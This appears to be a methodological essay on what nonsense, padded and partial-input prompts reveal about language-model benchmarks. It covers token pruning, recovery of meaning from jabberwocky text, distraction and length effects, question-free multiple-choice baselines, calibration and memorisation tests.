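Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, started with readable demonstrations and deleted tokens until the rest looked like gibberish. Their program, PromptQuine, works roughly like this:

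1. Make 30 copies of a prompt that has one labelled example per class.
2. Delete one to four random tokens from selected copies, without changing the order of the rest.
3. Score the new prompts on a few labelled examples and use the better ones for the next round.
4. After up to 10,000 prompts, compare the best ones on 200 validation examples and test the winner on new data.

They compared it with RLPrompt, which builds a short string of tokens, and Promptbreeder, which has a language model rewrite readable instructions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent across six classification tasks, including film reviews, news topics and natural language inference.

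| Model | Intact examples | RLPrompt | Promptbreeder | PromptQuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 50.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma-7B-it | 61.5 | 66.0 | 67.6 | 72.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 69.6 | 67.5 | 75.8 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 72.6 | 68.7 | 78.7 | 81.0 |

With four examples per class, the pruned prompts reached 81.3% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 72.0% for intact ones. Wang and colleagues write that the gibberish "always matches or surpasses" the best prompt optimisers, which slightly overstates their results. On news topics with GPT-2, RLPrompt scored 75.3% and PromptQuine 66.7%. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Wang and colleagues report two scores for RLPrompt with the same Llama model, 76.3% and 85.9%, and PromptQuine's 79.5% falls between them.

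The gains were also uneven. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pruning added 19.8 points at telling opinions from plot descriptions, but only 0.3 points on film reviews, where the intact examples already scored 95.9%. In school mathematics, pruning a single worked example raised that model's score from 68.0% to 76.4%, while eight intact examples gave 78.5%. Pruning did not improve Qwen2-7B's score. Results also varied with the template used to lay out the original examples. On the inference task, pruned prompts scored from 60.8% to 75.1% depending on the template, a range of 14.3 points, compared with the 5 points between PromptQuine and Promptbreeder.

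Deleting words doesn't help by itself. PromptQuine had to search for the right words to keep, and it removed about 53% of the tokens on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Two programs that shorten prompts without such a search removed 30% and 71% and scored 68.1% and 55.7% respectively, both below the intact examples. Randomly pruned prompts also rarely did well.

One pruned prompt for the opinion task keeps a good part of the original's content. It still contains an opinion, "completely void of anything remotely interesting", followed by its label, "Viewpoint: subjective". The second example, a plot summary about three roadworkers and a gold nugget, has lost its label and been reduced to fragments such as "group three" and "instant million". The new sentence is still followed by "Viewpoint:", the cue for an answer.

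Label words remained in many of the pruned prompts. Removing them lowered accuracy slightly on average. Removing both the label words and cues such as "Sentiment:" lowered it much more, though accuracy rose for some inference prompts. Min and colleagues similarly found that the set of labels and the layout mattered in ordinary demonstrations.

Pruning sometimes worked even when Wang and colleagues replaced the labels with arbitrary words, such as "5" and "Butterfly". With intact examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 50% on the opinion task, which is chance. After pruning, four prompts averaged 75.4%, and the best reached 91.3%. The intact examples may already have shown what each label meant, and the deletions may have made this easier to pick up. Or the search, which used labelled data, may have kept deletions that happened to make the right label more likely. Either way, the pruned text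 helped the model tell the classes apart, although a person would struggle to say how.

### Recovering the meaning of nonsense words

Nobody has to search for a text to make it informative. Take an invented sentence:

> The florp was brunking because nobody had snedded its mip.

In "The florp was brunking because nobody had snedded its mip", the florp is a single thing that has a mip, and it was brunking for a while because someone failed to do something to the mip. The sentence could describe a dog whining because nobody had filled its bowl, or an engine smoking because nobody had changed its oil, but not a recipe or a weather forecast. Word order matters too, since "Nobody had snedded the florp because its mip was brunking" uses the same nonsense words but reverses cause and effect. If the next sentence is "We took it to the vet", the engine no longer fits.

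Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, gave models passages in which most of the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) were replaced with random pronounceable strings. They kept the word order, endings such as "-ed" and function words such as "if", "the" and "from". In a passage on American law, "federal law" became "sprarb phlaint". Gemini 2.5 Pro translated the result back into a passage about federal law overriding state law, though it turned the medical devices in the original into cigarettes. Gemini 3 Pro recovered much the same meaning when every content word was replaced with "BLANK".

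That passage came from a published paper, so the models may have seen it in training. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas therefore also tested a sports article on the day it was published. Gemini identified American football and a one-year deal for $12 million, helped by the numbers, which the researchers had left in. But it named the wrong teams and wrongly stated that an underpaid player had been put on waivers. In another test, a question about whether Dutch bacon is safe to eat raw came back as a question about MSG. When the researchers restored the word "Netherlands", OpenAI's o3 produced a question about Dutch smoked beef.

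In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on 150 passages of fiction, screenplays and podcasts. They scored each translation by the similarity between its embedding and that of the original. The average was 0.59, compared with 0.43 between a translation and a random passage of the same genre. The model clearly recovered something specific to each passage, but the best examples aren't typical. Lupyan and Yang also warn that in the middle of the scale, a translation with the right gist can score the same as one with the wrong gist and a few correct details.

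Replacing every content word with "BLANK" gave the same average similarity, though with more variation between passages, so recovery generally didn't depend on the same nonsense word recurring. Removing auxiliary verbs, prepositions or punctuation reduced the similarity, and passages with a larger share of function words were easier to recover.

Memory explains some of the best results, since the only passage the model recovered completely came from *Great Expectations*. To test its role, Lupyan and Yang matched nine unpublished student essays with nine texts the model had seen in training. The average similarity was 0.61 for the essays and 0.69 for the familiar texts. Nine pairs are too few to rule out an effect of memory, but the essay results show that the model can partly recover text it hasn't seen.

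Only reasoning models succeeded at the task. Instruction-tuned models without extended reasoning did it badly, and base models couldn't do it. People can also recover some meaning from such text. In an earlier experiment that Lupyan and Yang describe, adults read a children's story of about 600 words in which "stronk" had replaced "cricket". Afterwards, 38% correctly chose "an insect" as the meaning of "stronk", compared with none of those who hadn't read the story.

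A passage of made-up words can have a recoverable topic even though no single word has a meaning of its own. This affects controls that researchers have used for years. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) put made-up words into sentences to separate grammar from meaning. Models in 2021 probably couldn't recover a topic from such text, so it may have worked as a control then, but it may be a poor control for a reasoning model in 2026. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces content words with real words of the same grammatical form, also to remove meaning while keeping the structure. The substitutes add misleading meanings, which may make the original meaning harder to recover, but the function words and word order remain.

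### Testing whether a control is empty

Since emptiness depends on the reader, a researcher has to test it on the model under study. Consider this control for a multiple-choice instruction: "Which of the following snops is trell? Drint with the florp of the snop only." A model could well recognise it as a request to choose the correct option and reply with its letter. A simple test would be:

1. Write control versions of the instructions for eight different tasks.
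2. Show the model one control text at a time, without the question, and have it choose the task from a list of eight.
3. Compare its accuracy with the chance level of 12.5%.
4. Repeat this with the real instructions, to check that the model can do the test, and with random characters, to detect a bias towards certain answers.

The gibberish of Batorski and colleagues would probably fail, because phrases such as "Pick the mark" and "One char" suggest multiple choice.

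A score well above chance shows that the text isn't empty, but a score at chance is much weaker evidence that it is. If the model identifies 5 of 40 control texts, which is the chance level, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 26%. The test also has to use the same settings as the benchmark, because a model that reasons at length may recover a meaning it would miss when answering immediately.

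The question can add clues too, just as "Netherlands" did for the bacon. What matters in the benchmark is whether the control text adds anything to the question $q$. If it doesn't,

$$P(T \mid c, q) = P(T \mid q)$$

It is hard to test whether meaningless text carries information when the input already makes the task clear, because even the real instruction may then add nothing. A better test uses inputs that fit several tasks, such as a film review that the model could summarise, translate or classify. If the model classifies the review more often after the control version of "classify" than after the control version of "translate", the control has carried part of the instruction.

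Observing a model's behaviour also reveals information that the model can't describe. A model asked to name the task behind an optimised string might label the string nonsense, yet produce the target sentence when asked to continue the string. Conversely, a model may decode text only when prompted to do so. Lupyan and Yang told the model that nonsense had replaced real words and asked for a translation. A model given the same text before a chemistry question receives no such request and may not decode it. Recovering a meaning on request therefore shows that the information is available, but not that it affected the benchmark score.

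These tests can show that a control carries information, but they can't prove that it carries none, because another prompt or a stronger model might still extract some. Random characters avoid this problem if the researcher draws them without reference to the task and doesn't choose among them by score.

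## What does a fall in accuracy with nonsense text show?

Accuracy can fall for several reasons when a control prompt, even one made of random characters, replaces the real instruction. Researchers often take the fall as proof that the model needed the instruction's meaning. But the added text can also lower accuracy itself, as counting to 100 did for Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic, and this inflates the content effect.

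| Possible cause | What happens | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost meaning | The model no longer knows what to do | Accuracy falls about as far when the instruction is simply absent |
| Longer input | The question gets less attention, or is further from the answer | Blank padding of the same length does the same harm |
| Distraction | The model works on the added text | Readable text does more harm than blank padding, and its topics turn up in the responses |
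| Unfamiliar text | The input is unlike the training data | Gibberish does more harm than fluent irrelevant text of the same length |
| Comment or query | The model discusses the nonsense or asks what the user means | Many responses contain no answer |
| Copying | The model gives an answer that it found in the added text | Wrong answers match the added text more often than chance would explain |

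### Blank and masked padding

Lengthening an input can hurt a model's performance even when the padding has almost no content. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, split benchmark problems into the facts and the final question, then added up to 30,000 tokens of padding. The padding was essays by the investor Paul Graham, spaces, or masked tokens. Masked tokens take up positions in the input, but the model can't use them, so the text available to it is the same as without padding.

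The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, with 30,000 tokens of padding. In the variables task, the prompt lists the values of 50 variables, and the model has to add three of them. HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

| Model | Task | No padding (%) | Essays between facts and question | Spaces between | Masked tokens between | Spaces before both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Variables | 96.0 | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
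| | GSM8K | 87.8 | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
| | MMLU | 63.2 | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |
| | HumanEval | 57.3 | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −18.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Variables | 68.0 | −66.0 | −28.0 | −34.0 | −17.0 |
| | GSM8K | 70.6 | −34.2 | −30.0 | −15.1 | −7.9 |
| | MMLU | 54.1 | −20.3 | −14.0 | −11.8 | −10.1 |
| | HumanEval | 34.8 | −34.8 | −11.0 | −7.9 | −9.8 |

Small differences between the columns mean little, because Du and colleagues ran everything once and Mistral's GSM8K score without padding ranges from 64.2% to 70.6% across the experiments. Its 30-point loss when padded with spaces may be based on only about 50 questions, since every score in that series is an even whole number.

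The models could usually still find the facts. When a separate prompt asked Llama to recite each MMLU problem word for word, it succeeded 97% of the time both with and without the essays, though its accuracy on the problems fell by 24 points when the essays were added. With 26,250 tokens of essays, Mistral's score on GSM8K rose from 35.5% to 66.7% when it first copied out the relevant text and then answered from that copy alone.

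Comparing the columns separates some of the causes. Readable essays lower Llama's accuracy by 37 points more than spaces do on the variables task, but by only 4 points more on MMLU, so distraction depends heavily on the task. When the spaces come before the facts, the facts stay next to the question, so attention dilution probably causes much of the loss. Masked tokens get no attention and can't dilute it, so the gap in positions is the likely cause of the loss in that case.

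Du and colleagues conclude that length alone lowers performance. Unfamiliarity may also contribute, because training data rarely contains 25,000 consecutive spaces or two neighbouring sentences separated by 30,000 masked positions. Masked tokens lowered Llama's score by 18 points more than spaces did on HumanEval, and by 13 points more on GSM8K. This gap is easier to explain if the model had trouble with an arrangement absent from its training than if distraction were the main problem. Du and colleagues also connect their results with earlier work that attributes such declines to the positions used in training.

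Most control prompts are far shorter than the padding in these tests, which started at 3,750 spaces. That amount lowered Llama's score by 11.5 points on MMLU but only 0.4 on GSM8K. Jang, Yang and Augenstein found that 256 spaces raised the same model's MMLU score by 2 points. Length is therefore unlikely to explain a fall in accuracy when gibberish replaces a one-sentence instruction, but it is a serious possibility when gibberish replaces a long document.

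Larger models mostly lost less accuracy. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o still solved every variables problem and lost 1 point on MMLU, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on GSM8K. Claude was the exception, and its MMLU score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. The paper prints identical results for Claude on two other tasks, so its figures may contain errors. The MMLU score is well below chance, so many of Claude's responses probably contained no readable choice. The paper shows how this can happen with an example in which a model, after 25,000 spaces, correctly states that a variable equals 100, then claims not to have its value and declines to answer.

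### Filling the window with documents

Readable documents can also cause large falls in accuracy when they fill most of the input. In *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (MIT, 2025) put irrelevant Wikipedia pages, financial statements and news articles after GSM8K questions, filling up to 90% of the model's context window (the most text it can take in at once). Accuracy fell by an average of 55.89% across ten models. The published figures are multiples of one question in 56, so they are evidently percentage points. Gemma-2-27B answered 47 fewer of the 56 questions correctly, GPT-4o answered 35 fewer, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, answered only 2 fewer.

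The fall in accuracy could have causes other than lost reasoning ability. On average, the models failed to answer about 30% of the questions, often because they fell into endless repetition. These failures could account for up to 30 of the 56 points. Llama-3.1-8B never produced an answer, so its 75-point fall is its whole original score. One printed response to a question about apps on a tablet begins with the history of an American military medal and moves on to the International Date Line. The model was evidently responding to the documents instead of the question.

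The prompt had encouraged this by introducing the documents as "some context you may find useful". The experiment also didn't test blank padding of the same length, so it can't separate the effect of length from that of distraction. Models with large context windows also got far more text than models with small ones, because the amount was set at 90% of each model's window.

Much shorter additions lowered accuracy less. Unneeded details about the people in a problem lowered it by 7.0 points on average, and an odd extra instruction lowered it by 8.5. These are net figures, since some answers improved. On a problem about how far Walt walked on Wednesday, a model answered 11 to the plain question, but when told to end every sentence with an exclamation mark, it wrote out the steps and reached the correct 13.

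Distraction is easier to measure if the amount of irrelevant material varies while the problem stays equally hard. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) does this with generated school mathematics problems. Each problem is a network of quantities with one correct path to the answer, and the quantities off that path are distractors. A program can add distractors without lengthening the solution. It can also check each step of the model's reasoning against the correct path to find where the reasoning went wrong, which a final score doesn't show.

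### Solutions to other problems

In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, irrelevant text did at least as much harm as the relevant text it replaced. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model from 2025, solved problems from two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, both with and without first reading four attempts at each problem. The last column shows the score from taking the most common answer among the four attempts.

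| Correct attempts among the four | With attempts (%) | Without attempts (%) | Most common answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 27.7 | 0.0 |
| One | 67.2 | 43.0 | 15.6 |
| Two or more | 88.7 | 59.7 | 96.0 |

When all four attempts were wrong, the model did 12 points worse than when it saw none. One might blame their faulty reasoning. To test this, the study replaced them with solutions to unrelated problems, matched as closely as possible in word count, and ran all three conditions again:

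| Text before the answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No attempts | 29.1 |
| Four wrong attempts at the same problem | 17.3 |
| Four solutions to other problems | 12.7 |

The presence effect is −16.4 points, with a 95% interval from −24.1 to −9.1. The content effect is +4.5 points, but its interval runs from −1.8 to +11.8, so relevant attempts may be no better than irrelevant ones. The first row shows that the model did better with no attempts than with either kind. Someone who saw only the last two rows might conclude that the model needed the relevant attempts, since accuracy was lower with irrelevant ones.

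Copying probably caused a good part of the harm, since 104 of the 192 wrong answers in the unrelated condition matched an answer shown in the prompt. Coincidence can't explain many of these matches, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Coincidental matches are more likely when the prompt shows attempts at the same problem, because separate attempts often make the same mistake. On AIME, 84.5% of the model's wrong answers matched one of the attempts when it had read them, but 37.1% matched even when it hadn't.

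The model answered 64 of 220 prompts correctly with no solutions and 28 with unrelated ones, a loss of 36. It copied an answer in 104 cases. If it would otherwise have solved 29.1% of these, its usual rate, copying accounts for roughly 30 of the lost correct answers. The true number may be lower, since a model probably copies more often when it is stuck and would have answered wrongly anyway.

The prompt also encouraged the model to copy answers. It introduced the attempts as "candidate solutions from independent attempts", told the model to reuse correct reasoning, and put each final answer in a heading. If the unrelated solutions came with the same introduction, they were misleading as well as irrelevant. Random characters would have contained no answers to copy.

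A further experiment changed only the answers displayed in wrong attempts at the same problem. Replacing them with other wrong answers made the model 6.8 points more likely to give one of the replacements, so the displayed value influenced it. Hiding the answers lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points, but hiding them was a weak test of copying because the same answers nearly always appeared elsewhere in the attempts.

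The scoring program could also have mistaken a quotation for copying, because it took the first valid answer in each response. The model might have quoted that answer from an attempt before correcting it. When the study generated new responses and scored the final answers instead, the loss from wrong attempts grew from 11.8 to 15.9 points. Only 15 of 161 apparent matches disappeared.

The model also wrote less when it had attempts to read. It produced about 8,300 tokens when it solved a problem alone and 1,700 when its prompt, about 18,700 tokens long, included four wrong attempts. Unrelated solutions may have shortened its reasoning in the same way, which would lower its accuracy even when it copied nothing.

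These results concern one small model and 60 problems, of which 55 had enough wrong attempts for the all-wrong condition. Only about 20 of those 55 contributed to the main statistical test, because the model scored the same on the others with and without attempts. The fall in accuracy was only narrowly significant, and it was concentrated in problems the model could sometimes solve. On the AIME problems that the model had failed 24 times out of 24, it scored zero in both conditions, so added text could not lower its score.

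### Neutral paragraphs

In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, every model started at 100% accuracy on questions about pictures, and irrelevant text lowered accuracy only slightly. The table gives accuracy in per cent after the first and last of four rounds of conversation for the two models that received both neutral and persuasive paragraphs.

| Added paragraphs | Qwen-VL-2.5-7B, round 1 | Round 4 | GPT-4o, round 1 | Round 4 |
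|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral every round | 97.8 | 95.2 | 99.2 | 97.0 |
| Persuasive once, then neutral | 64.3 | 61.5 | 70.1 | 68.7 |
| Persuasive every round | 64.4 | 56.6 | 69.9 | 66.5 |

Qwen's accuracy fell 36 points after one persuasive paragraph and 2 points after a neutral one. The small decline over later rounds may not be an effect of length either. In the main experiment, a question the model missed once was counted as wrong in every later round, so occasional errors could only add up. The neutral runs probably used the same rule.

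Several differences could explain why neutral text did much less harm here than unrelated solutions did in the mathematics experiment. A neutral paragraph favours no option, so it offers no answer to copy. It is also far shorter than four competition solutions. The model only had to pick an option, so it had no long solution to cut short. The questions were also easy, since the researchers kept only the 920 of 2,000 that all eleven models could answer.

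Accuracy on easy questions can stay the same even when a prompt affects the model. On the questions where InternVL3-8B resisted persuasion in all four rounds, its accuracy didn't change, but the share it answered with more than 99% confidence fell from 84.9% to 38.8%. Neutral text might also lower a model's confidence without changing its answers to easy questions, and the same text could then reduce accuracy on harder ones.

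### Models that object to nonsense

Models differ widely in how readily they challenge nonsense. BullshitBench (2026), created by Peter Gostev of the AI-comparison company Arena, tests this with 100 questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics that use real technical terms but make no sense. Three language models grade each response as clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance of the nonsense.

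Across 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the rate of clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the highest. Qwen 3.5 reached 78%, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro 48%, and GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Large 2%. Newer models have since replaced several of these, so the ranking is out of date. The graders agreed about 80% of the time, which is enough to establish a spread this large but not to rank models with close scores.

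A model may score lower under a gibberish control because it responds to the nonsense instead of answering the question. Its output might be a question about what the text means, a suggestion that something went wrong with the message, or a discussion of the text that uses up the length limit. Each response without an answer lowers the parse rate and therefore the score.

Suppose two models are each correct on 80% of the questions they answer. If one responds with a question about the gibberish instead of an answer 2% of the time, and the other does so 25% of the time, they score 78.4% and 60%. The second model would appear to depend much more on the real instruction, although both are equally accurate when they answer.

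This is an inference, because BullshitBench measures pushback, not accuracy. Its questions are incoherent, so the right response is to challenge them. A gibberish control usually leaves a sensible question in place, which a good model could answer while also mentioning the strange text. To test the inference, researchers could run the same gibberish control on models from both ends of the BullshitBench ranking and count the responses that give no answer.

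If accuracy falls partly because models query the nonsense instead of answering, the effect is probably larger in recent experiments than in older ones. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every vendor accepted nonsense at least half the time until late 2025. The effect could also vary between settings of a single model. Arena found that extended reasoning reduced pushback in several model families, so a model might query the gibberish when it answers immediately but ignore it when it reasons at length.

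## What does it show when the question itself is emptied or removed?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers kept the question intact and changed the text around it. If a model does well without its instruction, the question probably made the task clear anyway. If it scores 60% on a four-option test without the questions, it must have found many answers in some other way, because guessing gives 25%. Emptying the question therefore tests the benchmark rather than the prompt. Researchers call a score obtained with part of the input missing a partial-input baseline.

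### Inference without the premise

Two studies from 2018 made such baselines well known in natural language inference. In SNLI and MultiNLI, two large datasets of this kind, the label is entailment, contradiction or neutral. Nobody should be able to label a hypothesis without its premise, but Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier to do so. It looked only at the words in the hypothesis and at pairs of neighbouring words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried a small neural network on ten datasets. These are some of their results, in per cent:

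| Dataset | Study | Always giving the most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Gururangan and colleagues | 34.3 | 67.0 |
| SNLI | Poliak and colleagues | 34.3 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI (familiar genres) | Gururangan and colleagues | 35.4 | 53.9 |
| SPR | Poliak and colleagues | 65.4 | 86.6 |
| SICK | Poliak and colleagues | 56.9 | 56.9 |

On SPR, the network scored higher than 80.6%, the best published result for models that saw both sentences. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets, and on the other four it gave that label every time.

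The clues in SNLI came from the crowd workers who wrote its hypotheses. They read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label, as quickly as they could. To contradict a caption, they often wrote that nobody was there, that someone was sleeping or that the dog was a cat. The guidelines may have contributed, since their sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs of entailment.

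Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test items into easy ones, which their classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. One of the best models of the time scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. But a model that used only the same clues as the classifier would have scored 0% on the hard items, so this model must also have learned a good deal from the premises.

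### Options without the question

Those classifiers had to learn the clues from many labelled hypotheses, but language models can find clues with only a few demonstrations. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) showed four open models the options of multiple-choice items without the questions. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter. LLaMA-2-70B did best, with 58.5% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. People wrote the correct continuations and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed the answers.

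To test for memorisation, they kept the question but replaced or removed the options. The model saw four copies of the correct answer, four blanks or no options, and had to name the right letter. Scores exceeded the baseline only once, and barely. But this test detects only a memorised letter. A model that remembered the wording of the correct answer would fail it and still do well when shown only the options.

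A model may also work out what the question was. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) gives an example whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could pick the can because it is the only drink, or it could infer that the question is about recycling and answer it with the knowledge the item is meant to test. In the 2024 study, LLaMA-2-70B wrote its own question for each set of school science options and then answered it. Among 43 cases where it chose the correct option and its question had an answer among the options, 42% of its questions meant the same as the original.

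Newer models are better at answering from the options alone. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested twelve models this way, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on school science. They also read the written reasoning of three strong models. When a model guessed the missing question and chose the right option, its guess matched the original question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong option. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model chose its answer, although this reasoning passed several checks, such as whether it mentioned clues the researchers had planted.

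Some correct answers plainly relied on shallow cues. One question was which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because everything else belongs in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

*BenchMarker* uses this distinction to look for faulty items. It counts an item as having a shortcut only if models can answer it from the options alone and their guess at the question doesn't match the original. GPT-5, the best model tried for comparing the guessed and original questions, agreed with human judgements 82% of the time. That is accurate enough to help estimate how common shortcuts are, but not to decide whether a particular item has one.

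### A habit can look like knowledge

A model can score above chance without even reading the options. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used 11,990 four-option items from Ukraine's examinations for judges. Without the questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 29.2% on a subset of 8,128 items, but it answered A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29.0% of them. Multiplying how often it chose each letter by how often that letter was correct, then adding the results, gives an expected score of 28.7%, so its letter preferences account for nearly all of its lead over chance.

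Ovcharov had chosen the subset to be free of clues. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered every item eight times without seeing the question, with the options in random order each time. It got 1,419 items right all eight times, compared with about 0.2 expected from guessing. Ovcharov removed every item it got right at least five times, and a few with too many unreadable responses, then tested other models on the rest. The figures are in per cent.

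| Model | Score without the question | Expected from letter habits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5 | 25.0 | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3 | 25.3 | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9 | 24.4 | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0 | 23.8 | +8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.2 | 28.7 | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.4 | 24.7 | −4.3 |

The strongest models can evidently recognise real law. For example, one item asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is "Perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one is "Perform various everyday transactions", which isn't legal language. Memorisation seems a less likely explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced a hidden wrong option almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, so it may have seen some of the items. But when the question was removed, it did no better on those items than on the others.

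For three models, Ovcharov also separated habit from content by putting the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. Suppose that a model ignores what the options say and chooses position $j$ with probability $q_j$. It is then right with probability $q_j$ when the correct option is there, so

$$\sum_{j=1}^{4} P(\text{correct} \mid \text{correct option in position } j) = \sum_{j=1}^{4} q_j = 1$$

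A model that chose only by position would average exactly 25% over the four positions, however strong its habit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a very strong habit, scoring 12.2% when the correct option came first and 65.0% when it came last. But it averaged about 36% over the four positions, so it was also using the content. GPT-5.6 had almost no habit and averaged about 50%.

### Correcting for a preference with "N/A"

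An emptied question can also be used to correct a model's answers. The method in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) starts from the fact that a model may favour one label whatever the input, for example because most of the demonstrations have that label. To measure this preference, one leaves the instruction and demonstrations in place, puts "N/A" where the question or text would go, and records the probability of each label. The correction divides the probabilities for a real input $x$ by these and rescales them to add up to one:

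$$\hat{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,/\,p(y \mid \text{N/A})}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\,/\,p(y' \mid \text{N/A})}$$

Here is an invented example with a film review:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with "N/A" | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Probability with the review | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Second row divided by the first | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| Corrected probability | 0.39 | 0.61 |

Without the correction, the model labels the review positive. But it gives "positive" a probability of 0.70 when there is no review, so this review made "positive" less likely. The corrected label is therefore negative. With two labels, the correction moves the threshold for "positive" from 0.50 to 0.70.

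In tests on news topics, *Calibrate Before Use* found that correcting with an empty input came close to the best possible correction of its kind. It also narrowed the gap in scores between good and bad prompts. The choice of empty input affected accuracy, though many choices worked well.

The method assumes that "N/A" has no bearing on the answer, but *Batch Calibration* (2023) disputes this for tasks that compare two texts. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. If both are "N/A", they match perfectly, and the model leans towards "entailment", the label for a sentence that does contain the answer. Suppose a model has no general preference for either label but gives "entailment" a probability of 0.80 for this pair. The correction would then treat 0.80 as neutral and change a correct "entailment" at 0.70 to the opposite label. Random words in place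 of "N/A" also failed on QNLI. As with other control prompts that look empty, the input carries unwanted meaning, but here it comes from the relation between two texts that mean nothing separately.

### Showing only the start of a problem

Removing only the end of a question can reveal whether a model has memorised it. Wu and colleagues used a test of this kind, which measures how often a model reproduces the missing text exactly and how often it reaches the right answer. Their test offered one explanation for the gain from placeholder Latin.

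One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given these words, Qwen2.5-7B produced the rest of the problem, which is to count the values of $n$ for which $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and solved it correctly. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different problem about divisors. The table gives results, in per cent, for models given the first 60% of each problem without a chat template.

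| Model | Benchmark | Right answer, full problem | Right answer, first 60% | Exact completion, first 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | MATH-500 | 74.0 | 49.6 | 43.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 43.6 | 15.0 | not given |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
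| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench (2025) | 7.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Exact completion is stronger evidence of memorisation than the answer scores, because a model can reproduce a problem it can't solve. Llama-3.1-8B's answer score of 2.4% doesn't show that it hadn't memorised the answers, since it did no better with the full problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved only 7% of LiveMathBench with the full text, so its answer score couldn't fall much when text was removed.

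Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly answered 15% of the MATH-500 problems without their endings, probably in part because some problems are predictable and some right answers turn up by accident. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 53.6% should be compared with something like that figure rather than with zero. The Qwen model kept about three quarters of its full-problem score, and the Llama model kept about one third.

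Short endings can be guessable too. With 80% of each problem visible, Llama-3.1-8B completed the text of 17.8% of MATH-500 problems exactly, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5 of the 30 problems from AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. With 60% visible, Qwen completed 6 AIME problems from 2024 and none from 2025. It scored about the same on both years when given the full text, so a difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap.

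### What a high or low score proves

If a model scores above chance without the question, and habit doesn't explain it, the model can answer some items without the question. We can't tell which ones from the score alone, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. If GPT-5.6 could work out the answer to a share $k$ of the judges' items from the options and guessed the rest at random, its score would be $k + (1-k)/4$. Setting this equal to 51.5% gives $k \approx 35\%$.

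A model that can answer without the question may still use it when it is there. On a sample of 400 of these items, GPT-5.6 scored 52% without the question and 96% with it, so it clearly used many of the questions. For items it got right both times, we can't tell from the scores whether it used the question or a clue in the rest of the item. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) likewise argues that success with part of the input proves only that this part contains a clue, and that a model given the whole input may not rely on it.

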